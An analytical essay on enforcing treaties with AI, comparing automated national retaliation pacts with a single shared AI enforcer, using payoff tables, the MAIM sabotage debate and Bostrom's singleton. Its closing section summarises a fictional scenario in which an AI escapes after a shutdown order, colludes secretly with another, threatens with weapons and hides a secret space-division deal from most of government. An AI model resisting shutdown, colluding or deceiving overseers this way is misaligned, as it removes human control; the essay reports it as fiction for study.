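# Enforcing treaties with AI: automated retaliation by each state or a single shared enforcer

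## The enforcement problem and the two arrangements

Treaty enforcement means getting states to keep their agreements. Inside a country, courts and police enforce contracts. A builder who takes a deposit and disappears can expect to be sued and eventually to face bailiffs. Because everyone knows this, strangers can sign contracts with each other. States have no equivalent system for their treaties. The International Court of Justice in The Hague can rule on disputes between governments that accept its authority, but it has no police. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or the use of force, but any of its five permanent members can veto the order. A government that signs an arms treaty with a rival therefore needs some other reason to expect the rival to keep it.

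AI might supply that reason in two ways. In a retaliation pact, each state runs its own AI, which detects violations by the others and punishes them under rules the state announced beforehand. With a shared enforcer, the states give the power to punish to one AI that no single party controls. No state has built either, so any judgement about how they would work must rely on theory, older treaties and experiments.

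### Why promises between states are hard to believe

The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that because wars and arms races harm both sides, two rivals should almost always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Even a state that is sure to win would rather get the same gains by treaty and keep its army intact. Fearon gave two main reasons why rivals fight anyway. One is that they hide their strength and intentions from each other, and so misjudge what the other would accept. The other is the commitment problem, in which they can see a deal that suits both, but neither can convince the other that it will keep the deal.

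A promise is believable if keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest when it falls due. Disarmament fails this test because once the first state has scrapped its weapons, the second has more to gain from keeping its own than it had before, and the first can do little about it. Even if the second state was sincere when it signed, its next government may not be, and the disarmed state can't rely on the signature to bind that government. So each side wants the other to go first. Negotiators can reduce the problem by splitting disarmament into small steps, so that neither side has much to lose at once, but this only helps until one of the steps is big enough to decide a war.

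Fast-moving technology makes the problem worse. A state that expects to be much stronger in two years cannot guarantee that it will still comply then, and its rival knows this. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described a version of the problem in September 2026 when he dismissed the idea of pausing AI development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a Center for American Progress paper that quotes him, argues that the two governments need only a shared grasp of the danger, not mutual trust, to begin serious talks. That is probably right about talks, but signing a treaty requires each side to give something up, and a shared grasp of the danger does not stop one side from leaving the other to make all the sacrifices.

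States have occasionally solved the problem by creating an authority above themselves. The American states gave a federal government its own army and courts, and members of the European Union accept rulings from a common court. But these partners already had much in common. Rival great powers have never given a global body enough force to make them keep their agreements.

### An example: a cap on autonomous weapons

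Suppose two states, A and B, agree to cap the number of autonomous weapons each may field, meaning weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight. The scenario is invented, but in November 2026 the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty, spent a week in Geneva arguing over rules for such weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while big arms producers including the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, Farge (2026) reported for Reuters in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. Every decision needed consensus, which let Russia block formal negotiations all week, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The US proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The countries eventually gave themselves two years to "elaborate" an instrument,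 without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Some had objected even to the word "negotiate", the conference president told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The countries have yet to settle which weapons they would forbid and which they would only regulate, so a numerical cap is some way off.

In every period of the invented treaty, each state chooses whether to comply or to cheat by secretly building above the cap. The table shows what each state gets as a result.

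| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A cheats** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The points stand for everything a government cares about here, mostly security and money saved. If both states comply, both are fairly safe and neither pays for an arms race. If both cheat, they end up in an arms race. If only one cheats, it gains a military advantage and leaves the other vulnerable.

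If B complies, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cheat and each gets 1, the bottom right corner of the table, although each would have got 3 if both had complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which police question two suspects separately and each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. It can happen even when neither side is malicious and both understand the table perfectly.

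The same payoffs make going first dangerous. If A visibly complies before B has decided, B can get 3 by complying or 5 by cheating, so B cheats. A expects this and doesn't go first.

The need for enforcement depends heavily on the payoffs chosen. If cheating alone brought only 2.5 instead of 5, a state that expected its rival to comply would want to comply too, and the two would need reassurance more than enforcement. Some real arms races may be like this. If cheating alone won the next war outright, 5 would be far too low, and any treaty would be harder to hold together. The payoffs in the table describe a case between these two, where a state gains by cheating alone but does not win everything.

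### Playing more than once

A treaty lasts for years, so each state can make what it does next year depend on what the other did this year. Game theorists call this repeated play. It helps enforce the treaty only if there is no known final year. Suppose both states know that the cap expires after ten years. In year ten, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both cheat. Nothing that happens in year nine can then affect year ten, so both cheat in year nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An open-ended treaty avoids this problem because it has no known last year from which to reason backward.

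The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next period relative to this one. With δ at 0.9, next year's 3 is worth 2.7 today and the following year's is worth 2.43. An endless run of 3s starting this year is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is 30. With δ at 0.2, the same run is worth only 3.75, and 3 of that comes from the first year. A government might have a low δ because it expects to lose power soon, or because it thinks new technology is about to make the treaty irrelevant, which is a serious worry with AI.

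The simplest way to deter cheating with the threat of future losses is grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the first violation and never again afterwards. Suppose A follows it and B is considering cheating. In the first year, B gets 5 by cheating instead of 3 by complying, a gain of 2. From then on A never complies, so B gets at most 1 a year instead of 3, a loss of 2 every year. With δ at 0.9, cheating is worth 14 to B in total and complying is worth 30, so B complies. With δ at 0.2, cheating is worth 5.25 and complying 3.75, so B cheats. At the higher δ, the cap is a self-enforcing agreement, meaning that each party keeps it because breaking it would lose that party more in future than it would gain now. Retaliation can therefore sustain the treaty if both sides value the future enough.

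A state playing tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. If B cheats in year one and complies in year two, A cheats in year two and complies again in year three. B gets 5 and then 0 over the first two years, instead of the 3 and 3 it would have gotten by complying in both. The punishment is much smaller than under grim trigger, but the treaty survives, provided that B accepts the 0 without retaliating.

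All of this assumes that each state correctly sees what the other did, and that both agree on whether it was cheating. That might be roughly true for tanks parked in a field, but it mostly isn't for software.

### Who detects, who rules, who punishes

Enforcement consists of three tasks. Detection is noticing an act. This is difficult for autonomous weapons, because the same drone can fly with or without the software that lets it choose its own targets, and a satellite photograph won't show whether that software is installed. Ruling is deciding whether the act breaks the treaty. If B has 400 drones that need a person's approval before each strike, but a software update could remove that step overnight, two honest readers of the treaty could disagree about whether the drones count towards the cap. Punishment is making the violator worse off, which might mean building above the cap in return,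 raising tariffs, cutting off supplies of computer chips or disabling the extra weapons.

The two arrangements differ in who does each of these.

| Task | Retaliation pact | Shared enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Each state's own AI watches the other state | One common AI watches both states |
| Ruling | Each state's AI applies that state's announced rules to what it has found | The common AI rules for everyone |
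| Punishment | The injured state's AI imposes the cost, using that state's own means | The common AI imposes the cost, using means the states have given it |

Suppose B builds 50 weapons over the cap. Under a retaliation pact, A's AI detects the extra factory output, matches it to a rule that A published when the treaty began, and orders the response in that rule, perhaps 50 extra weapons for A. B's AI may have reached a different conclusion about the same 50 weapons, and no one has the authority to decide which system is right. With a shared enforcer, the common AI gathers the evidence, rules that B is over the cap and penalizes B without any action by A, for example by taking a large deposit that B paid when it signed.

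The pact leaves the payoff table unchanged and relies on repeated play. A state that cheats alone still gets 5 that year, but it does worse in the years that follow. A shared enforcer can reduce the 5 directly. To do so, it must hold something the states would be hurt by losing, such as money, weapons or control over computing hardware, and they have to hand this over before they know how the enforcer will use it. They also have to build the enforcer so that no single party controls it, although somebody must train the system, house it and supply its electricity. A retaliation pact is a much smaller step because each state keeps its own weapons and its own off switch. But a state that can switch off its retaliation can also back down, and its rival knows that. Designers can also choose a split arrangement, which divides the three tasks between a common body and the states.

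### Where matters stand in late 2026

Neither arrangement exists, and the nearest official steps are talks and statements of principle. The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade consultations in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for serious AI incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to swap methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November,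 Xi urged coordination on safety and Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On 30 November, Britain proposed a "Manchester Compact" in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which it will seek during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact would cover human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a commentary for the think tank Chatham House, judges that Britain needs both the US and China on board. An incident channel and independent checks would help detect violations, but none of these plans yet includes a way to rule on violations or punish them.

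Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the American account of a conversation, and a week later Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Taken at face value, the understanding would rule out any AI, national or shared, that answered a violation with a major strike on its own authority. It would still allow an AI to respond by raising tariffs or stopping chip shipments.

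## The case for retaliation by each state's own AI

A government that joins a retaliation pact gives up very little. It keeps its weapons, its spies and its own judgement about what counts as a violation, and it can leave when it likes. The pact creates no new body that might turn on its founders or fall into a rival's hands. It also relies on the threat of retaliation, which nuclear powers have used to deter each other for decades, so supporters don't have to explain why a great power would suddenly accept such a pact.

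Nuclear deterrence may well survive advanced AI. Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, argues that AI won't let one nuclear power reliably disarm another in a single strike, because the attacker could never rehearse it and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off networks. But nobody would believe a threat to launch a nuclear attack because a state had exceeded the hypothetical treaty's cap on autonomous weapons by 50 drones. A treaty like this needs smaller threats, and whether those are enough depends on how much each state cares about the future.

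### How patient the states must be

In the invented treaty, complying forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Against grim trigger, cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a state gains by cheating for a year before the other reacts. The denominator is the difference between a state's payoff from a year of cheating alone and its payoff from a year in which both cheat. With these payoffs, the cap holds if each state values next year at least half as much as this one.

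*A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) gives a general form of the same test, which compares the gain from stopping now with the expected present value of continuing. Here the gain from stopping is 2. Continuing is worth 2 a year more than an arms race, starting next year, which has a present value of 2δ/(1 − δ). The two are equal when δ is 0.5.

Grim trigger is the harshest threat that the payoff table allows. A state can always get at least 1 a year by cheating, so no strategy by the other state can push its payoff below that. If the two states' patience is below 0.5, they need either penalties from outside the table, such as tariffs, or a shorter wait between the violation and the response to deter cheating.

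### What a faster response is worth

Suppose cheating goes unanswered for L years instead of one. The cheater collects 5 a year for L years and 1 a year afterwards, which is worth (5 − 4δ^L)/(1 − δ). Complying is still worth 3/(1 − δ), so the treaty holds only if δ^L ≥ 0.5.

| Years before the response (L) | Lowest δ at which the treaty holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

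Two governments with a discount factor (δ) of 0.8 could keep the treaty if each retaliated within three years of the other's cheating, but not if retaliation took four.

The formula also works for periods shorter than a year. Grim trigger failed with δ at 0.2 a year, but that is equivalent to about 0.87 a month, or about 0.5 over five months. This is high enough for the same impatient government to comply if it expected a response within five months. Treaty designers can do little about how long a government expects to stay in power, but they can shorten the response time by buying better sensors.

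This is probably the best reason to use AI in enforcement, but its strength depends on which part of the delay the AI removes. L runs from the first day of cheating to the day the punishment hurts. If B hides a factory for four years, it hardly matters whether A's AI then takes a week or a second to respond. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that very capable AI could help monitor arms control agreements, but point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Some punishments are also slow. Building 50 weapons in reply takes months, while a tariff can start the next day. The calculation also assumes that the gains from cheating arrive evenly over time. If a few weeks of secret advantage could win a war, a five-month response would come too late.

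### Why the rules need announcing

Repeated play can sustain many outcomes besides mutual compliance. Suppose B cheats every third year and A puts up with it because A expects a permanent arms race if it objects. A averages 2 a year and B about 3.7, and both do better than the 1 they would each get in the arms race. If both are patient enough, this can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing its strategy alone. The general result, called the folk theorem, is that with enough patience, repeated play can sustain nearly any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself.

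This only partly helps a treaty. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) note that players may disagree about which equilibrium they want, and that strategies built on punishment add good outcomes without removing the bad ones. Two states that both cheat forever are also in equilibrium, and selfish players may punish those who cooperate. Observers also can't easily tell which equilibrium they are seeing. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, used the prisoner's dilemma to show that almost any behaviour over a finite stretch of an endless game is consistent with equilibrium. Ten years without a violation would therefore not prove that fear of retaliation had prevented one.

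If both states publish in advance what they count as cheating and how they will respond, they settle on one of many possible patterns of behavior, and each knows what the other expects. But a published rule triggers the same response to a false alarm as to a real violation.

### Threats that cannot be called off

Once grim trigger has ended the treaty, both states would gain 2 a year by restoring it, and B knows this before it cheats. Suppose B expects A to forgive it after one bad year. Cheating then gives B 5 in the first year and 1 in the second, instead of 3 in each. Because the second year counts for less, B gains by cheating at any δ below 1. If A punishes for two years, B complies when δ is at least 0.62. With three years the threshold falls to 0.54, close to the 0.5 needed under permanent punishment.

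A's threat therefore works much better if A can't forgive early. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that a player in bargaining or war can do better by giving up its freedom to change its mind. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) traces the idea to him and gives the example of a player who hands the game to an agent with irreversible instructions. An AI with fixed orders to punish would be such an agent. A government that has promised tariffs may back down when its own importers complain or an election approaches, but a program would impose them on the date set by its rules.

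Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might let states make binding commitments, which could serve coercion as well as cooperation. A state could bind itself to punish a neighbour for its choice of allies as well as for cheating on a treaty. Even a credible threat may provoke a rival instead of deterring it.

### Programs that read each other

A state could also let its rival read the AI's instructions. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would want to change their own.

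Suppose the weapons cap lasts for only one year, so that no future punishment can protect it, and both states leave the choice to programs. A submits this one:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, comply. Otherwise, cheat.*

If B submits the same text, both programs comply and each state gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program cheats and B gets at most 1. B therefore can't gain by changing its program, and neither can A. This reasoning doesn't depend on the discount factor, so the method would work even for governments that cared nothing about next year. It would also work in the last year of a ten-year treaty, when ordinary retaliation breaks down.

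A's program only compares two texts. If each program instead had to predict what the other would do, the two might never finish running. Kalai and colleagues built a model of conditional commitments that avoids this circularity. They proved that in any two-player game, such commitments can reach every feasible outcome that gives both players at least what each could secure alone. Those outcomes again include lopsided ones, so the states would still have to bargain over which programs to submit. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to games in which players have secrets. It gives examples in which the parties can reach an efficient deal if they can make disclosure conditional, but not if they can only choose whether to disclose. Conditional disclosure might suit a government willing to open its weapons plants only if its rival does the same.

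Matching texts exactly would be too brittle for a real treaty, since one stray space in B's copy would trigger the punishment. A and B would also need different programs because their laws and weapons differ. And most modern AI systems consist of billions of learned numbers, and even their makers can't reliably predict from those numbers how a system will act in a new situation. To get the benefits of readable code, states would probably have to write the rules for judging and punishing violations as short, ordinary programs and use trained models only for detection.

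### Is it the real code, and who holds the switch?

All this assumes each state runs the program it published. A state might secretly run a harsher one, or publish a harsh program as a bluff and run nothing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the US could reassure other countries about its AI, for example by writing respect for their sovereignty into the documents that specify a model's behaviour, or by using hardware to rule out certain capabilities. Similar measures could make a retaliation program easier to trust, provided the rival could inspect them.

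Even if A publishes its code and runs exactly that code, it could feed the program doctored satellite images. B can't check the images without learning a good deal about A's satellites. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites research on this kind of trade-off by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to endanger the state that allows them. A retaliation pact eases the problem because A wants B to believe in the punishment, so A has good reason to let B examine the part of the system that carries it out. But A would find it much harder to prove that it has no second, hidden program.

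The owner can also switch the program off. If A's president can stop the tariffs with a phone call, B must again guess whether A will forgive. Katzke and Futerman argue that a commitment must be as strong as the stakes, and that no realistic commitment between states could change the incentives when survival is in question. That seems right for the gravest cases, but the commitment need not be perfect for a cap on drones. A law that kept the program running for three years would do nearly as well as one that kept it running forever, as the figures of 0.54 and 0.5 show. States will want to keep some kind of off switch in case of error, but A could agree that any shutdown would take effect only after 60 days' public notice. A leader who wanted to forgive B would then have to do so openly, whereas without the program the leader could forgive B simply by not retaliating.

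Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that a cheater's own AI might enforce the treaty. He proposes a broad public agreement that anyone who breaks a treaty on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) should lose more than they gain. A future AI trained on public text would know of the agreement and might refuse to reward makers who broke the treaty, or might punish them. This needs no inspectors, but it works only if the AI cares about the agreement. Manheim accepts that an AI loyal only to its makers might not care, and replies that building one would be disastrous for the makers themselves. The pact is also harder to defend as a way to protect sovereignty, because a government whose own AI may punish it has given up quite a lot of control.

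### Sabotage before the fact

The current proposal closest to a retaliation pact is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that if one state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could begin with covert interference in model training and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres. As in a retaliation pact, each state uses its own means and answers to no common authority.

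A retaliation pact, though, punishes B after it has cheated and got what it wanted, while under MAIM, A tries to stop B from ever getting it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, draw the same contrast between nuclear deterrence, which rests on retaliation, and MAIM, which rests on pre-emption. They use it to answer *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, which objected that states could not count on reliable retaliation or on knowing who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM needs neither, because the risk of losing the project deters a state whoever the saboteur is. A retaliation pact can't be defended in this way, because A's AI must know whom to punish.

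*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason for acting early. In a nuclear standoff, an attacker weighs a prize V against the damage D from retaliation, given a probability π that its first strike destroys the other side's arsenal. Leaving aside a fixed cost, attacking pays only if V is greater than D(1 − π)/π. V must exceed D if π is 50%, and 99 times D if π is 1%, in which case both sides can safely wait. The paper assumes that the winner of a race to human-level AI would dominate the loser so completely that the loser could not retaliate. If so, the most important violation, winning that race, cannot be punished after it happens. But if nuclear arsenals survive, as Fearon expects, the loser could still retaliate.

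### The critics of MAIM

Much of the criticism concerns the red line, the point at which sabotage becomes justified. Hendrycks's example is a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without human help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this comes very late and that developers could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. It also finds the plan circular, because states need inspections to see whether a rival has crossed the line but need a believable threat to get the inspections. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would struggle to observe each other's progress.

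Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals have seemed unwilling to test that threshold. They also expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. But AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI, as Rendall and colleagues observe, so a foreign government would have to distinguish heavy AI assistance from full automation without access to the laboratory. MIRI's argument seems stronger on this point. It proposes drawing the line earlier, around chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, although this would delay some of AI's benefits.

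The critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. MIRI points out that developers can restore the last good version of a damaged model, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it in the handful of tabletop exercises that MIRI's analysis draws on. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that leading data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

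In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research institute RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state loses its AI project whether it gives it up voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. In the invented payoffs, if sabotage leaves a cheater with 3, the same as complying, cheating brings 3 when the sabotage works and 5 when it fails, so it is never worse than complying. If sabotage leaves the cheater with 1, because it has wasted money and made an enemy, complying becomes the better choice once sabotage works more than half the time. Hendrycks and Khoja do expect a state that races anyway to lose more than its project, since it must spend heavily on protecting its sites and reveals its intentions by doing so. But MIRI thinks that to make the losses large enough, rivals would probably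 have to threaten things other than the AI project, which would turn MAIM into deterrence by punishment and make it more dangerous.

Heavy protection also brings dangers. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with ballistic attack. Mazarr says that MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to win by striking first. He proposes that each power promise not to attack the other's AI and that each make its own systems hard to disable. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race to superintelligence creates the danger with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at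 least gives states warning steps and a reason to accept inspections.

Like MAIM, a retaliation pact has trouble with red lines, but it depends less on successful sabotage. A tariff can work without stopping B's project if it costs B more than the project is worth, which is plausible when the project is 50 drones but much less so when it is superintelligence.

### Whether fear is enforcement enough

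Katzke and Futerman argue that a treaty on superintelligence may need hardly any enforcement. They start from two beliefs held by people who want the US to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a rival would treat an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the project. The US could also lose control of a system able to defeat any army, or whoever ran the system could overthrow American democracy. A rational government would then prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if it expected others to.

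This makes the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state does best by doing what the other does, whether that is cooperating or cheating. The table in *The Manhattan Trap* fits that description only if the second player's payoff comes first in each pair. Then each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival 0. If a state believes with probability p that the other will hold back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that monitoring could be far from perfect and still suffice, and that the prospect of war "may be enforcement enough", in which case no state would have to automate its retaliation.

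The conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. In another of their examples, the US puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10% and the chance that China will build one if the US doesn't at 20%, and it counts both outcomes as equally bad, so it races. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint, whereas the threshold in the table is 11%. The example leaves out the risk of war, which would lower the 90% threshold by an unknown amount.

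The argument also applies only to technology that its owner fears. The autonomous weapons in the hypothetical treaty are useful to whichever state has more of them, so A would not comply just because it trusted B to. That treaty still needs a punishment that both states find credible.

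## The case for one shared AI enforcer

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that nobody can rely on a promise unless some common power can punish whoever breaks it. Without such a power, a person who keeps their side of a bargain first has no assurance that the other will follow. States A and B face this problem with their weapons cap. Hobbes proposed that everyone give up their right to use force to a single sovereign, provided that everyone else did so too.

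Hobbes saw that kings live in the same lawless condition towards each other, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in neighbouring kingdoms. But he didn't ask them to submit to a sovereign. He thought states could bear the condition better than individuals, because a kingdom on bad terms with its neighbours can still keep its own people safe enough to work. Supporters of a shared enforcer think that AI will make rivalry between states harder to bear, and that it may also provide a sovereign that isn't just another government.

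Suppose an enforcer in the invented treaty catches a cheater with probability q and imposes a penalty worth F points in the same year. If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 5 − qF on average by cheating, so complying is better when qF is above 2. If B cheats, A gets 0 by complying and 1 − qF on average by cheating, so complying is better when qF is above 1. When qF is above 2, each state therefore does best by complying, whatever the other does.

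As with the programs that read each other, this result doesn't depend on the discount factor or on the treaty being open-ended. But the penalty F must be large if the enforcer is poor at detecting cheating. F must exceed 4 if the enforcer catches half of all cheating, and 20 if it catches a tenth, which is more than the payoff from six years of mutual compliance.

### Why states might trust an AI with force

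The 2026 essay *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that rival powers might trust an AI with the force they have always refused to give a global body. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, named after the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, which is the danger of war when a rising power is about to overtake an established one. The trap is a form of the commitment problem because the rising power can't guarantee how it will act once it is stronger. The author labels the essay speculative and credits Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, with the idea that AI could end such traps.

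The main claim is that an AI in control of weapons could come with strong guarantees that it would follow a particular set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. The officers of an international army have home countries and careers to consider, and the next commander may read the rules differently. An AI enforcer could also check compliance without exposing a state's secrets. State A might let a shared AI examine its satellites and factories if it was sure that the AI would tell state B only whether A had complied.

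Each state would give up its weapons in exchange for whatever it could negotiate, and could spend the savings on other things. The author expects small early agreements to grow into comprehensive ones, perhaps very fast, because states that can agree on a deal would rather settle the balance of power permanently than leave it open to challenge. Such agreements could leave the world with a single military power, though the better-known way to reach that outcome is for one state to outgrow all the others.

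### Can the AIs make the deal, and will humans trust them?

According to *Freeing Thucydides*, the treaty route works if the AIs can construct such a deal and if humans trust the AIs.

The AIs might fail to build a shared enforcer because their owners forbid them to bargain. The author thinks this is unlikely, since leaders could negotiate themselves or use a different AI. A country could rule out a deal only if it had already used the same commitment technology to bind itself against making one.

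States with conflicting goals can still both do better by avoiding war. Suppose A and B both want an island worth 10 points, A would win a war for it 70% of the time, and each would lose 2 points by fighting. A expects 5 points from war and B expects 1. If they draw lots instead, with a 70% chance for A, they expect 7 and 3. Both should therefore prefer the draw, as long as something makes the loser accept the result. The exception is a party that values its rival's losses for their own sake. The author finds this case contrived, but that dismissal seems too quick, since some human wars have come close to it.

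Checking the enforcer is harder, since its weights (the learned numbers inside it) don't reveal how it will act. If the two sides' AIs trained a successor together, one of them could subtly sabotage it, and any tool for checking the result would itself need checking. The author replies that verification only has to be good enough. Very capable AIs could inspect each other's weights or hold the enforcer's weights in joint custody, and states have written workable treaties without being able to read the minds of each other's leaders. The author guesses, without much confidence, that sufficiently powerful AIs could verify the enforcer well enough.

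The author expects people to trust AIs more as they depend on them more. As armies and economies automate, the AIs that propose the deal will be ones that leaders already rely on, and the deal only has to be better than a pre-emptive war or falling hopelessly behind within months. Leaders may well come to sign this way. But a leader whose own AI explains why the deal is good has no independent check on it, so signing would be weak evidence that the enforcer deserved trust.

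Timing is probably the weakest part of the case for a shared enforcer. One objection in the essay's comments is that as the stakes rise, the fear of losing becomes intolerable and "the situation ends in fire". The comments also include a request for an argument that AI will improve coordination faster than it increases the risk of someone taking everything. The author answers only in part, accepting that faster change makes commitment problems worse but adding that higher stakes also put more pressure on states to negotiate. That pressure is no use if the enforcer isn't ready, and the author concedes that building and verifying the deals could take so long that one state wins first.

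### Bostrom's singleton

Much of the case for a single enforcer goes back to the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory. It could be a world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. The machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and stay almost invisible in daily life. A singleton's great advantage is that it could stop arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. The danger is that nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it, whereas people can emigrate from a bad state and rival states can overtake it.

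In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered when a treaty needs an enforcer. Sometimes detecting cheating is enough, because the threat that the injured party will withdraw deters it. Detection isn't enough when the cheater would gain so much that it no longer cared how the others responded, as might happen if it won a race to superintelligence. A retaliation pact helps least in this case. Bostrom's solution is an independent agency with enough police or military strength to enforce the treaty against one or even several members. The members would jointly oversee the agency's design so that they could all trust it.

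An agency that could enforce even a few rules against great powers would be enormously powerful. Bostrom accepted that it would in effect be a singleton, "a global superintelligent Leviathan". The plan also depends on reliable methods for choosing an AI's goals. Bostrom was describing a world that already has superintelligence, where the designers might be superintelligent themselves and so much more likely to succeed. His argument is therefore less useful to governments that want a treaty before anyone builds superintelligence.

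In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. Such predictions have failed before. A commenter on *Pause at least after unipolarity* recalls that in 1950 Bertrand Russell expected a world government, a global war or a population collapse by 2000. The commenter also cites Richard Ngo's suggestion that a single centre of power may seem natural because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. Russell's mistake weakens the claim that states will be forced to accept a shared enforcer, since the nuclear powers got through those 50 years without one, but it doesn't show that such an enforcer would fail.

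### Consensus-1

The most detailed public sketch of a shared enforcer is Consensus-1, a fictional AI that first appeared in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. It returns in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), from the same group of forecasters.

In the 2026 story, three AIs make the deal. Elara-3 is American and serves its makers. Agent-4, also American, has its own goals and escapes after the President orders its shutdown. Deep-2 is Chinese and secretly Agent-4's ally. When an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre brings the world close to war, Agent-4 and Deep-2 reveal to Elara-3 that they control conventional and biological weapons. They offer to leave Earth to Elara-3 if the three divide the rest of the universe, with half for Deep-2 and a quarter each for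 the other two. The three AIs then design Consensus-1 to publicly enforce an arms control treaty on AI and secretly enforce the division of space. Only the highest levels of the US government know about the secret job.

Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips. These have to be new chips that can run nothing else, so a state that seized a building full of them couldn't use them to train a rival AI. The AIs estimate that factories will need nearly a year to make enough of these chips.

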